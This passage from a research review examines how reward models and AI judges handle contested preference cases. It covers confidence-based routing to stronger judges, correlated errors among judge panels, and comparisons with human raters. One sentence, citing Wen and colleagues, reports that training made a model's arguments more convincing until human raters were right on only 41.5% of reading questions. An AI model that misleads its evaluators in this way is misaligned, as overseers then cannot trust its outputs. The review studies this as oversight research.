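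Rao and Callison-Burch then calculated what would have happened if doubtful cases had gone to a language model. They compared the result with the best single judge on each panel, whether a classifier or a language model. With Jev as the classifier, the largest gain was 2.7 points, using a confidence cut-off chosen with hindsight. When they chose cut-offs on half of the texts and tested them on the other half, the largest gain was 2.5 points. In their main set of runs it was 1.5 points, and the combined system did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine panels.

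To beat the language model alone, a combined system has to keep enough verdicts that the classifier gets right and the language model gets wrong. With Jev, the best version of the system had at most 14 such verdicts per graded panel. By contrast, one version of Decider was already the best single judge on six panels, so it had little to gain from the language models.

A second model may correct few of the first model's errors. On the essays, Gemini matched the human score on 52.8% of the items that Decider got right, but on only 9.4% of those that Decider got wrong. If Decider had passed Gemini the essay items it was likely to get wrong, Gemini would usually have got them wrong too.

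Comparing a combined system with the best single judge can hide an improvement over the classifier. On the essays, Jev matched the human score on 13.4% of items and Gemini on 29.8%. The best combination of the two equaled Gemini, so it counts as no gain in this comparison, although it more than doubled Jev's accuracy. A developer who relies on something like Jev would benefit from sending those cases to Gemini, but using the confidence signal to decide which ones to send would not improve accuracy further. The signal can still save money, since on seven panels a combined system with Jev first matched the best language model at less than half the cost.

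### Shared errors or missing instructions?

Some of the AI judges' "errors" may come from differences in instructions, which we should consider before applying these results to reward models. The human raters had each benchmark's own instructions, while the AI judges had versions written by the researchers. The human raters gave one of the top two scores to 36.3% of the essay items, whereas Jev and the three language models gave one to no more than 4.2%. If the raters followed conventions that the AI judges never saw, all the judges would make the same mistake for a reason largely unrelated to their abilities.

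The prediction of 50.3% accounts for a judge being too strict in general, because it uses the judge's own habits on similar items, but it can't account for a convention that applies only to particular kinds of text. Missing conventions don't explain everything, though, since Decider matched the human essay scores about as often as individual raters did (51.0% and 51.4%).

Human disagreement probably accounts for some of the rest. On the panels with several raters per item, the raters disagreed about the right score in 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. A judge that gives the minority's answer in such a case is marked wrong only because the gold label is the majority's answer or the average. All the raters agreed on the other ten, so those errors are harder to excuse.

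Rao and Callison-Burch's results may also not apply to reward models that compare whole answers. Jev and Decider judged each criterion separately, and most items used graded scales, where two judges can both be wrong but give different scores. The results do refute the assumption that a differently designed judge will make different mistakes, but they don't show how often a strong AI judge repeats a reward model's errors on contested cases.

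### Whether stronger models err more alike

Stronger judges make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may overlap more. Rao and Callison-Burch cite two studies that suggest this. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies. Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

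In Rao and Callison-Burch's own test, more expensive models repeated 94.8% of Jev's most confident errors, almost as many as the cheaper models had. They repeated 79.8% of Decider's, down from 86.5% with the cheaper models but still far above the 47.8% expected if errors were independent. Two of the three more expensive models were older than the cheaper ones they replaced, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of capability.

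Shared training data are one plausible reason AI judges repeat the same errors. Decider's developers, for example, labeled some of its training examples with an OpenAI model closely related to GPT-5.6 Luna. Two models that learned from the same labels could easily make the same mistakes, even if only one of them writes out its reasoning.

Faulty gold labels would produce the same pattern without any shared weakness. If 5 of 100 labels were wrong, two perfect judges would both contradict those five, and researchers would record five errors for each judge and complete overlap. Weaker judges would add their own errors on other cases, which would reduce their measured overlap. Measured overlap could therefore rise as judges improve, even if their real mistakes were independent.

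On hard material, where gold labels are often unreliable, some of the errors that AI judges seem to share may well be errors in the labels. In Huang and colleagues' study, new experts nearly always sided with the AI checker against the earlier expert labels. Having new experts relabel the cases that several strong judges all get "wrong" would show how many of their shared errors are real.

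## When sending a case to a judge improves the result

A judge that shares many of a reward model's errors may still correct enough of the others to be worth asking. It has to be right more often than the reward model on the particular cases it is sent, by enough to justify the cost of asking.

### The optimal rule

In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) worked out the best way to choose which cases to send on in a cascade, where one model handles every case and passes some to a second model that needs more compute. Their experiments used image classifiers, but the argument also fits a reward model and a judge.

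Count a wrong verdict as a cost of 1 and a call to the judge as a cost of c. Keeping the reward model's verdict on case x has an expected cost of 1 − P(reward model right). Asking the judge has an expected cost of 1 − P(judge right) + c. Asking is therefore cheaper when

$$P(\text{judge right}\mid x)-P(\text{reward model right}\mid x) > c$$

If a wrong verdict costs a developer a dollar and a judge call costs two cents, the developer should send the judge every case where the judge's chance of being right is more than two percentage points higher than the reward model's. A developer with a fixed budget would rank the cases by this difference and send them to the judge, starting with the largest, until the money ran out. In the example, sending a case to the judge by mistake, or failing to send one, costs little when the difference is close to two percentage points.

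Nobody knows these probabilities for a new case, so most systems use the reward model's uncertainty and ignore the judge's chance of being right. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this works as well as the optimal rule if the judge's lead over the reward model is largest on the cases the reward model is least likely to get right. This is true if the judge is equally accurate on every case. It is also true if the judge gets worse on the cases where the reward model is less reliable, as long as the judge's accuracy falls more slowly than the reward model's.

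The orderings can come apart, as in these three invented cases:

| Case | Reward model right | Judge right | Judge's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers that divide people | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| A poem in a language the judge reads badly | 55% | 45% | −10 points |
| A proof with a subtle gap | 60% | 90% | +30 points |

The optimal rule sends only the proof to the judge. If there is money for one call, a system that sends the cases it is most uncertain about would choose the divisive answers, which would not improve the result. If there is money for two, it would also send the poem, which would make the result worse.

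Jitkrittum and colleagues produced failures like these in experiments. In one, the second model was a dog specialist, trained on every dog picture in a large dataset but only 2% or 4% of the other pictures. A router that used only the first model's confidence sent the specialist all kinds of pictures that the first model was unsure about, including many the specialist handled badly. Taking the specialist's confidence into account as well gave clearly higher accuracy for the same number of calls. When the second model had trained on all the pictures, using its confidence made little difference. Human experts are often specialists too, like the chemist in *ChemExplain* who did much better within one domain.

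In another experiment, the researchers gave random labels to the training images from 10 or 25 of 100 classes. Neither model could do better than chance on those classes, but the router still used much of its budget on them because the first model was unsure. Cases where people want different answers could waste a judge's time in the same way.

Routing by confidence also worked poorly when the test data differed from the training data. Both models were trained on 500 pictures of some classes and only 50 of others, then tested on all classes equally. The larger model did better on the rare classes, but the smaller model's confidence was a poor indicator of which pictures to send. In RLHF, the assistant's answers change during training, so a reward model's confidence may become less informative as its errors come to matter more.

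### How much routing gains

The improvement over using the reward model alone follows from simple accounting. If a system routes a share s of its cases, then

$$\text{gain} = s \times (\text{judge's accuracy} - \text{reward model's accuracy})$$

with both accuracies measured on the routed cases. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, 14.6% × 10.8 points = 1.6 points, which is the rise from 87.7% to 89.3% when people took over the sentences the AI was unsure of. Accuracy on the other sentences doesn't enter the formula, so a judge that is worse overall can still improve the result.

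The formula also explains why researchers compare their routers with random routing. Randomly chosen cases resemble the whole set, so the gain from sending them is s times the judge's overall lead. Any gain beyond that comes from choosing cases where the judge's lead is larger than it is overall.

### A reward model backed by DeepSeek-R1

Xu and colleagues tested sending cases from a reward model to an AI judge, first on benchmarks and then while training an assistant. They selected pairs of answers that were unfamiliar to a single reward model, a stand-in for pairs on which several reward models disagree.

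They built the reward model from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using 6,766 human comparisons of chat answers from the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset. It computes a raw margin g for each pair and divides it by u, the measure of distance from the training data described earlier, to get the final margin:

$$p = \frac{g}{u}$$

Irreducible uncertainty shows up in g, which is close to zero if raters were evenly divided over similar pairs in the training data. The router uses only u, so a familiar question that divides people stays with the reward model. The separation isn't perfect, because a question can be both unfamiliar and divisive, in which case the judge may declare a tie.

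Computing u takes one model and one pass over each pair, which requires less compute than running an ensemble. The model's accuracy on RewardBench was 87.3%, slightly below the 87.7% for an ordinary version of the same model.

The judge was DeepSeek-R1, with no extra training for the task. Its prompt listed six criteria, including helpfulness, correctness and safety. The judge's verdict replaced the reward model's whenever u exceeded a chosen cut-off.

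On RM-Bench's 11,943 pairs, the researchers tried several uncertainty cut-offs and compared each with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. The last column divides the gain by the share of pairs sent, which gives the judge's lead on the pairs selected for uncertainty.

| Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs | Implied lead of the judge |
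|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% | n/a |
| 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 35 points |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 34 points |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 32 points |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 32 points |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% | 20 points |

When the system sent the most uncertain 10.7% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1, accuracy rose by 3.6 points, so the judge must have been about 34 points more accurate than the reward model on those pairs. Its lead over the whole benchmark was about 20 points, so the judge was especially useful on the pairs selected by uncertainty. The 34-point figure is approximate because the published averages weight chat, mathematics, code and safety equally, regardless of how many of the routed pairs came from each.

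These figures give only the difference between the two accuracies. A lead of 34 points could mean that the judge was right 90% of the time and the reward model 56%, or 70% and 36%. The judge would be equally useful in both situations, but we could trust its verdicts much more in the first.

The benchmark's three difficulty levels give some idea of the judge's own accuracy. In the easy pairs, the better answer has the more impressive style, while in the hard pairs the worse answer does.

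| Pairs | Reward model right | DeepSeek-R1 right | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.2% | 94.0% | 7 points |
| Normal | 72.0% | 91.3% | 19 points |
| Hard | 44.9% | 78.9% | 34 points |

The judge's accuracy fell by 15 points from the easy pairs to the hard ones, while the reward model's fell by 42. Routing on doubt works because of this difference. But pairs that are hard by design are not always unfamiliar to the reward model. When 44.1% of all pairs went to the judge, accuracy on the easy pairs was only 0.4 points below what the judge achieved alone, but accuracy on the hard pairs was 13.6 points below. Many of the reward model's errors about style evidently had a u below the cut-off, so they were never sent to the judge.

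On RewardBench, the judge's lead over the reward model was concentrated in fewer pairs. Sending the judge, DeepSeek-R1, the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.6%, close to the 92.3% it reached by judging every pair. These figures imply that it led by only about one point on the remaining pairs. In the safety section, however, random routing reached 91.6% and uncertainty routing only 90.0%. Uncertainty routing may have sent the judge few safety pairs, or the wrong ones.

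The judge also took longer on uncertain pairs, so the number of calls understates the time spent on them. Sending them to the judge still gave better results than random routing in the same amount of time. On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds and gave an accuracy of 90.6%, while random routing made many more calls in that time and reached 89.1%.

### Smaller gains in the trained assistants

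Xu and colleagues then used the combined system to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 19,456 prompts. Llama wrote four answers to each prompt, which makes six comparisons, and each answer's reward was its average margin over the other three. A verdict from DeepSeek-R1 counted as a margin of 2 for the answer it preferred, or 0 for a tie.

The resulting assistants' scores differed much less than the benchmark accuracies. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, an assistant trained with the reward model alone beat a version of GPT-4 from 2024 or earlier in 28.1% of comparisons. Sending the most uncertain 18.3% of training comparisons to the judge raised this to 29.8%, while sending a similar share at random gave 28.5%. The confidence intervals extend about two points either way, so none of these differences is clear by itself. On AlpacaEval, a similar test that corrects for answer length,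 the figures were 25.4% with the reward model alone, 26.5% when the most uncertain comparisons went to the judge, and 26.0% when random ones did.

Uncertainty routing beat random routing at all three cut-offs on both of these tests, and that consistency is more persuasive than any one difference. On MT-Bench, though, an assistant trained with random routing tied for the best score. AI models graded all three tests, so the results don't show whether people would have noticed an improvement.

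Small gains are about what we should expect. If the judge gets 18% of comparisons and is 10 points more accurate than the reward model on them, overall accuracy rises by only 1.8 points. The judge's lead on chat answers may not be much larger than 10 points. On RM-Bench, its lead was 36 points for mathematics and 34 for code, but only 10 for chat and 1 for safety.

The share of cases that went to the judge at the same cut-offs also differed greatly between the benchmark and training. At a cut-off of 1.30, the judge received 44.1% of RM-Bench pairs but only 9.0% of the comparisons in training. A developer who used the benchmark to budget for judge calls in training would have overestimated the number needed nearly fivefold.

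### Why constructed right answers favor routing

RM-Bench is a favorable setting for a judge because its designers knew which answer in each pair was better. They built many of the pairs around a subtle error in one answer, so a judge that finds the error can match the gold label. Little of the uncertainty is irreducible, so a sufficiently good judge could correct nearly all of the reward model's mistakes.

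Ordinary chat comparisons include near-ties and cases that divide people, and sending these to the judge is largely unhelpful, as in the label-noise experiment of Jitkrittum and colleagues. Because u leaves out irreducible uncertainty, it should avoid some of these unhelpful calls, but a benchmark with few divisive cases can't show how well it does so.

The 34-point lead on RM-Bench is therefore closer to a best case than to a typical result on everyday training data. It may be about right for mathematics and code, where training data also have checkable answers.

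### The judge's own accuracy on doubtful cases

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured what the gains from routing don't show. Its cheap model was Jev, the classifier that Rao and Callison-Burch also tested, and its judge was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The 4,850 items were response pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench, and short answers to check against supplied evidence. The paper counted a case as doubtful if Jev's confidence in its own verdict was below 0.9.

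| Jev's confidence | Items | Jev right | GPT-6 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or higher | 3,744 | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| Below 0.9 | 1,106 | 67.7% | 75.0% |
| Below 0.6 (included in the row above) | 214 | 55.1% | 69.6% |

GPT-6 was 7 points more accurate than Jev on the doubtful items, so sending them to GPT-6 was worthwhile. But it was still marked wrong on a quarter of them, and on 30% of the items where Jev was least confident. Some of these apparent errors are probably due to faulty labels. When a team member checked 26 evidence-based answers that both models had supposedly got wrong, the evidence contradicted the benchmark's label on 24.

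On the most doubtful items, GPT-6's and Jev's errors overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict. GPT-6 was right on 63 of the 96 items that Jev got wrong (66%), and the table implies that it was right on about 86 of the 118 that Jev got right (73%). If their errors were independent, the two rates would be equal. The heavy overlap that Rao and Callison-Burch found among Jev's most confident errors may therefore be a poor guide to the cases a router sends on.

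The researchers also tested an actual reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, as the cheap first step. It decided a pair itself if its scores for the two responses differed by at least 4, and otherwise passed the pair to GPT-6. They compared this combined system with GPT-6 alone. The combined system's gain in accuracy over GPT-6 equals the share of pairs the reward model decides, multiplied by its accuracy lead over GPT-6 on those pairs.

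| Benchmark | Pairs the reward model kept | Combined system compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 76.4% | +2.84 points |
| JudgeBench | 33.7% | −6.67 points |

On RewardBench, the reward model kept roughly 1,020 pairs and got 38 more of them right than GPT-6 would have. On JudgeBench, it kept only 91 pairs and got 18 fewer right than GPT-6 would have, so its accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower even on pairs where its margin was large. The combined system was still far more accurate on JudgeBench than the reward model alone, which scored about 71%, but it was less accurate than GPT-6 alone.

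Gains over the best single judge are usually small. Rao and Callison-Burch, for example, found a limit of 2.7 points. For strong judges, the main benefit is lower cost. With Jev as the first step and a cut-off fixed in advance, the combined system scored 93.4% on 1,610 new pairs at 41% of the price of GPT-6 alone, which scored 92.5%.

Confidence was less useful when the worse answer had the more elaborate style. Among RM-Bench pairs on which Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, it was wrong on 1.5% of the easy ones and 7.9% of the hard ones. Sending cases from Jev to either of two GPT models would hardly have improved the results on longer answers that the models had to check for false statements without reference text. On those answers, all three models agreed with the human labels only 54–56% of the time, and Jev's confidence did not distinguish its correct verdicts from its errors.

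### Setting the cut-off

No single cut-off worked for all the benchmarks. To stay within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy, a system starting with Jev had to send a judge none of the RewardBench pairs, 11% of the evidence-based answers and 90% of the JudgeBench pairs. A developer therefore needs labeled examples from the data the system will handle to choose a cut-off.

Li and colleagues repeatedly simulated choosing the cut-off that sends the fewest pairs to the judge while keeping accuracy on the labeled sample within two points of the judge's. In 40–50% of trials, the chosen cut-off lost more than two points on the remaining pairs. It tends to use up the full two points on the sample, leaving no margin for chance variation. Requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within two points reduced the failure rate to about 5% with 96 labels. Choosing separate cut-offs for RewardBench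 and JudgeBench reduced it to 0.6%.

The stricter method was also tested on two new sets of pairs with checkable answers, using 100 labeled pairs from each set to choose the cut-offs. On the 570 remaining pairs, the system exactly matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, while Jev alone scored 76.1%. But careful routing sends most pairs to the judge when the cheaper model is weak, and here the system sent 74% of them to GPT-6, so it cost only a quarter less than using GPT-6 for every pair.

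### Learning where to route

A router can also estimate the difference in the optimal rule directly. Jitkrittum and colleagues scored each labeled case +1 if only the second model was right, −1 if only the first was right, and 0 otherwise. They trained a small neural network to predict this score from the first model's output probabilities. The network could learn which kinds of cases the second model handled well, without running that model on new cases. Learned routers did better than routing by confidence in the experiments with the specialist, the noisy labels and the changed data.

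Trained routers did not always do better than confidence alone. They gave no improvement when the second model's errors followed no pattern the router could detect. A router could also memorize its training cases, even with only 64 and 16 units in its two hidden layers. Routing is harder still with reward models, because a reward model comparing two answers gives the router a single margin, while an image classifier gives it probabilities for 100 or more classes. The router would need some information about the text to learn that a judge is good at proofs and bad at poems.

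*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) presents a router that uses the text to choose among four small reward models for each pair of answers. An earlier method chose one model for a whole batch. The router contains a 135-million-parameter language model trained on 50,402 labeled pairs. It addresses the problem of which reward model to believe when they disagree. It doesn't need an expensive judge, but it can't correct a case that all four models get wrong.

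Training the router also requires data on how well the judge does on many cases, and collecting those verdicts costs money. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that most methods assume the experts' answers are already available for training, and proposes limiting how many the system requests during training. For human judges, this cost could easily exceed the savings from better routing, particularly if raters improve or leave and the router has to be retrained on their strengths.

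### Dividing cases between people and AI judges

An AI judge can label every pair of answers first, with people handling the cases it gets wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) finds those cases with a reward model trained on the AI's labels. It sorts the pairs by the reward model's margin in favor of the answer the AI preferred. Pairs with large positive margins probably have correct labels. Where the margin is strongly negative, the system reverses the label without human review. People label the doubtful pairs next to these in the ranking, and the process repeats with a new reward model.

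On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and a set of Reddit summaries, routing only some cases to people produced labels about as close to the original human ones as a fully human-labeled dataset, with 6–7% of the human work. But the study treated the original human labels as correct, and many in HH-RLHF are doubtful. It also reports that assistants trained on its labels outperformed those trained on the full set of human labels. That would be surprising if the human labels were all correct, and it suggests that exactly reproducing them is the wrong goal. The study shows that routing can save human work, but it can't show how often people were right on the cases they received.

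Human labels can also help an AI judge with cases that no person reviews. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave AI judges up to eight human-labeled comparisons with each new pair, along with notes on how objective and controversial the task was. A person's verdict on one doubtful case may therefore improve the AI's verdicts on others, a benefit that is missed when the value of human review is measured one case at a time.

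The benefit of carefully choosing which cases people judge depends on how many AI verdicts are available. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) tested this with 17 AI judges on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbot answers. The budgets ranged from 32 to 512 human labels and from 256 to 1,024 AI verdicts. The paper's method for choosing comparisons beat the main alternative at every combination of budgets, but for a given number of human labels, its relative advantage shrank as the number of AI verdicts grew.

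A router that sends people only the doubtful cases will never reveal the errors that the AI makes confidently. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes a rule that avoids this, although it is meant for comparing language models rather than correcting individual verdicts. The rule uses predicted preferences, which can come from an AI judge, to set the probability of asking a person about each comparison. That probability never falls to zero, so some confident cases still reach a person. Those cases provide the only direct check on whether the rest should have been left to the AI.

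## Adding more raters

If a single judge is too often wrong on contested cases, one remedy is to ask several and take a majority vote. The classic argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. If raters vote independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than a single rater, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

Suppose each rater picks the better of two answers 60% of the time. The majority of a three-rater panel is then right 64.8% of the time, because all three raters are right in 21.6% of cases (0.6³) and exactly two are right in 43.2% (3 × 0.6² × 0.4). With nine raters, the majority is right 73.3% of the time, so going from one rater to nine multiplies the cost by nine and adds 13 percentage points of accuracy. With 101 raters, the majority would be right 98% of the time.

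| Each rater's accuracy | 1 rater | 3 raters | 9 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60.0% | 64.8% | 73.3% |
| 40% | 40.0% | 35.2% | 26.7% |

### Two ways the theorem fails on hard cases

When raters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority vote less accurate, as the bottom row shows. In Wen and colleagues' study, raters were right on only 41.5% of reading questions after training had made the model's arguments more convincing. If all those questions were equally deceptive, the majority vote of nine such raters would be right about 30% of the time.

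Adding raters can lower accuracy even when the average rater is right more than half the time, because the theorem applies to each case separately. If every rater has a 90% chance of being right on half the cases in a batch and a 30% chance on the other half, one rater gets 60% of the batch right on average. A majority vote of nine raters gets almost all of the first half right but only about 10% of the second, for an overall accuracy of 55%. Contested cases may well include many like those in the second half, since whatever misled the reward models can mislead the raters too.

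The theorem also fails when errors are correlated. Nine copies of the same model, each giving the same verdict, are no better than one. To measure less extreme overlap, let φ be the average correlation between two raters' errors and σ² the variance of one rater's errors. For a panel of k raters, the share who are wrong then has a variance of σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. For n independent raters it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

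$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

The formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling, where people from the same neighborhood tend to give similar answers. The panel counts as its full number of raters when φ is 0 and as a single rater when φ is 1.

### Nine AI judges

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli applied this formula to a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges' main task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In a typical pair, the first sentence describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones and the second says she is listening to music. Of 100 people, 93 chose "neither", presumably because headphones can be silent.

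The human labels came from *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020), which collected 100 labels for each pair. For two of its three datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the paper selected pairs on which only three of the five original raters had agreed. These pairs are a stand-in for cases where reward models disagree. The paper did not filter the third dataset, AlphaNLI, this way. In that dataset, raters choose which of two events better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end.

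Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each dataset and took the most common human label as the gold label. On MNLI, the errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.391. With nine judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = \frac{9}{4.128} = 2.18$$

Five judges would already have provided 1.95 effective votes, and an unlimited number of similar judges would provide at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, there would probably have been no items that all nine got wrong.

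To measure how much the overlap hurt the results, Kohli simulated independent judges. Each simulated judge confused particular labels about as often as the real one did, with rates estimated separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. Kohli repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, which is much closer to a reward model's task.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel right | Best member right | Simulated independent panel |
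|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel barely matched its best member on MNLI and did worse on the other three. On MNLI, it did not even reach the roughly 75% we would expect from three independent judges of average accuracy. Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the randomness of the output hardly affected the effective number of votes, and having the judges reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Using only the best judge from each of the seven families didn't help either, giving 1.93 effective votes.

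The panel's vote was least accurate where the judges disagreed. It was right on 90.9% of the 319 MNLI items with a unanimous verdict, but on only 63.1% of the other 681. On the 116 items where the judges split five to four, the majority was right only 46.6% of the time. A system that calls in a large panel because two or three AI judges disagree will mostly be adding votes on items like these. Even unanimous verdicts warrant some suspicion, since they were wrong about once in eleven items, whereas nine independent judges who all agreed would have been wrong about once in 5,000.

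Other studies have also found that panels seldom beat their best member. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of the ten possible three-member juries drawn from the five best small judges was right 89.61% of the time. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, at a third of the cost. Rao and Callison-Burch also pooled their judges' verdicts, and the pooled verdict was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge's. None of these studies compared a panel with the reward model it would replace.

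### Weighting the votes

A plain majority vote may waste information because it counts a weak judge as much as a strong one. A developer who has gold labels for some cases can weight each judge's vote by that judge's accuracy on them. Kohli estimated such weights on four fifths of the items and tested them on the rest. Accuracy on MNLI rose from 72.0% to 72.2%.

The Dawid-Skene method, from 1979, estimates the weights without gold labels. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority verdicts, and uses them to estimate how often each judge confuses one label with another. It then recalculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the judges who now look reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. If a judge often says "contradiction" when the answer is "neither", its "contradiction" verdicts will therefore get little weight.

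Dawid-Skene assumes that judges' errors are independent given the right answer. Judges that share a bias often agree with one another, so the method overestimates their accuracy and gives them more weight. On MNLI, its accuracy was 70.7%, slightly below that of a plain majority vote. On AlphaNLI, it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing 11% of the gap to independent voting, the most that either method closed on any dataset. A third method, which weighted judges to offset the correlations between them, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI.

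### When the gold label is itself a majority

Kohli's gold labels are questionable on the items that matter most here. In another pair from Nie and colleagues' data, the first sentence describes a person gliding with a parachute, and the second says the person is falling to safety with it. Fifty people thought the first sentence implied the second, and fifty thought it neither implied nor contradicted it. The dataset has to list one label as correct, so judges who prefer the other share an "error" that raises φ.

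Ambiguity clearly affected the results. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were among the third of items with the most human disagreement. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer to these 51 items. But ambiguity is not the whole explanation, because the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Li, Yu and Li (*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, 2026), a different team from the one behind *JEV-as-a-Judge*, gave samples from the same three datasets to 32 AI judges. They compared the judges' vote shares with those of the 100 people, rather than using a single gold label. If 60 people chose one label and 40 another, a panel that split 60–40 would match them exactly, while a unanimous panel would be far off.

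They then worked out how many randomly chosen people would match the crowd's vote shares as well as the 32 judges did. The expected squared error of m random people is J/m, where J is the expected squared error of one person. On MNLI, J is about 0.454 and the judges' error was 0.197, so the judges were equivalent to 0.454/0.197, or 2.3 people. They were equivalent to 3.7 people on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. By extrapolation, doubling the panel to 64 similar judges would add the equivalent of only 0.04 to 0.12 of a person.

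The figure of two effective votes thus depends partly on how Kohli defined an error. With Kohli's definition, the 32 judges had 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes, fewer than Kohli's nine judges had on each of the three datasets. Measured by how many different directions their deviations from the human shares took, the 32 judges were equivalent to 4.2 to 6.5 people. But judges can deviate in many directions and still have an average far from the human one, so the lower figures better indicate what voting achieves.

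These results also come mostly from short classification tasks. Whole answers differ in accuracy, tone and completeness, so judges might notice different things and their judgments might overlap less. But they might also all favor the longer answer. The RewardBench figure of 1.99 gives little reason to expect less overlap, though nobody has measured the effective number on pairs selected because reward models disagree.

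### Panels of people

Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same three datasets, about twice as many as the nine AI judges provided. Two assumptions in this comparison favor the human panel.

For each item, Kohli drew ten labels from the pool of 100, treating the people behind them as interchangeable. This simulates a panel recruited at random for each item. A company's regular team of ten, who learned the task from the same trainer and discuss hard cases together, could easily have more errors in common. The gold label is also the crowd's most common answer. If most people misread a sentence, their misreading counts as correct, so people can never be wrong as a group, a protection the AI judges lacked. Human panels may still have an advantage, but it is probably smaller than a factor of two.

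Larger human panels give more stable verdicts. Nie and colleagues had a second group of 100 people label 200 items from each dataset, and the two large groups preferred the same label on 86% of the MNLI items and 94% of the SNLI items. The original five-person majorities had matched the first large group on only 68% and 75%. Part of the improvement comes from how Nie and colleagues chose the items. They took only those on which the first five raters had nearly split, so a fresh panel of five would probably have matched the large group more often. But the two groups of 100 still disagreed on 14% of the MNLI items, and when opinion is almost evenly divided, no affordable panel will settle which label more people prefer.

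The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues gives better evidence that human voting improves accuracy and not just stability. The majority was more than five points more accurate than a single rater. If the raters' errors had been independent, about five ratings per sentence would have raised accuracy by nearly 15 points, so human raters share some errors too.

Selecting and training raters may be cheaper than adding more. Nie and colleagues used tests to exclude about half of their applicants and gave the rest practice items with feedback. On easy items, a single remaining worker was eventually right about 92% of the time, which they compare to a five-person majority in earlier work. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different items, and practice on easy items may not help with hard ones.

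### The case for diverse AI panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), an influential early study, seems to contradict Kohli's. It proposed replacing GPT-4, then the default AI judge, with a panel of three smaller models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). Using all three cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4. In one test, the judges decided whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer. The cases were not selected for difficulty or disagreement. The figures are Cohen's kappa with human verdicts.

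| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel clearly beat GPT-4, but so did the panel's best member, and the two differed by at most 0.014 in either direction. GPT-4 was a weak baseline on this task. Verga and colleagues suspected it was using its own knowledge of the facts instead of just comparing the two answers. When they told it not to overthink, its kappa on Natural Questions rose to 0.725.

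The two studies are compatible because they compare panels with different judges. Verga and colleagues showed that a panel can beat a particular large judge, while Kohli showed that a panel seldom beats its own best member. Kohli's panel did beat its average member on MNLI, where the nine judges averaged 67.5% and voting scored 4.5 points higher.

A panel is therefore useful when nobody knows which judge is best. In Kohli's study, the best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. A developer would have needed gold labels to find that out, and contested cases seldom have them. A mixed panel also dilutes each model's preference for its own answers. Verga and colleagues compared accuracy scores from each judge with scores from people, and the panel's deviations from the human scores varied least across the tested models.

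The choice of members matters more than their number. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two members. In all eight tests, at least one way of doing this raised the panel's accuracy, by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and made its errors more varied. The judges removed ranked in the top six and their replacements ranked 15th or lower, so a mediocre judge with unusual errors can help a panel more than another strong one. But the gains are small, and Li and colleagues chose the replacements on the same items they used to score them.

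### Modeling the shared bias

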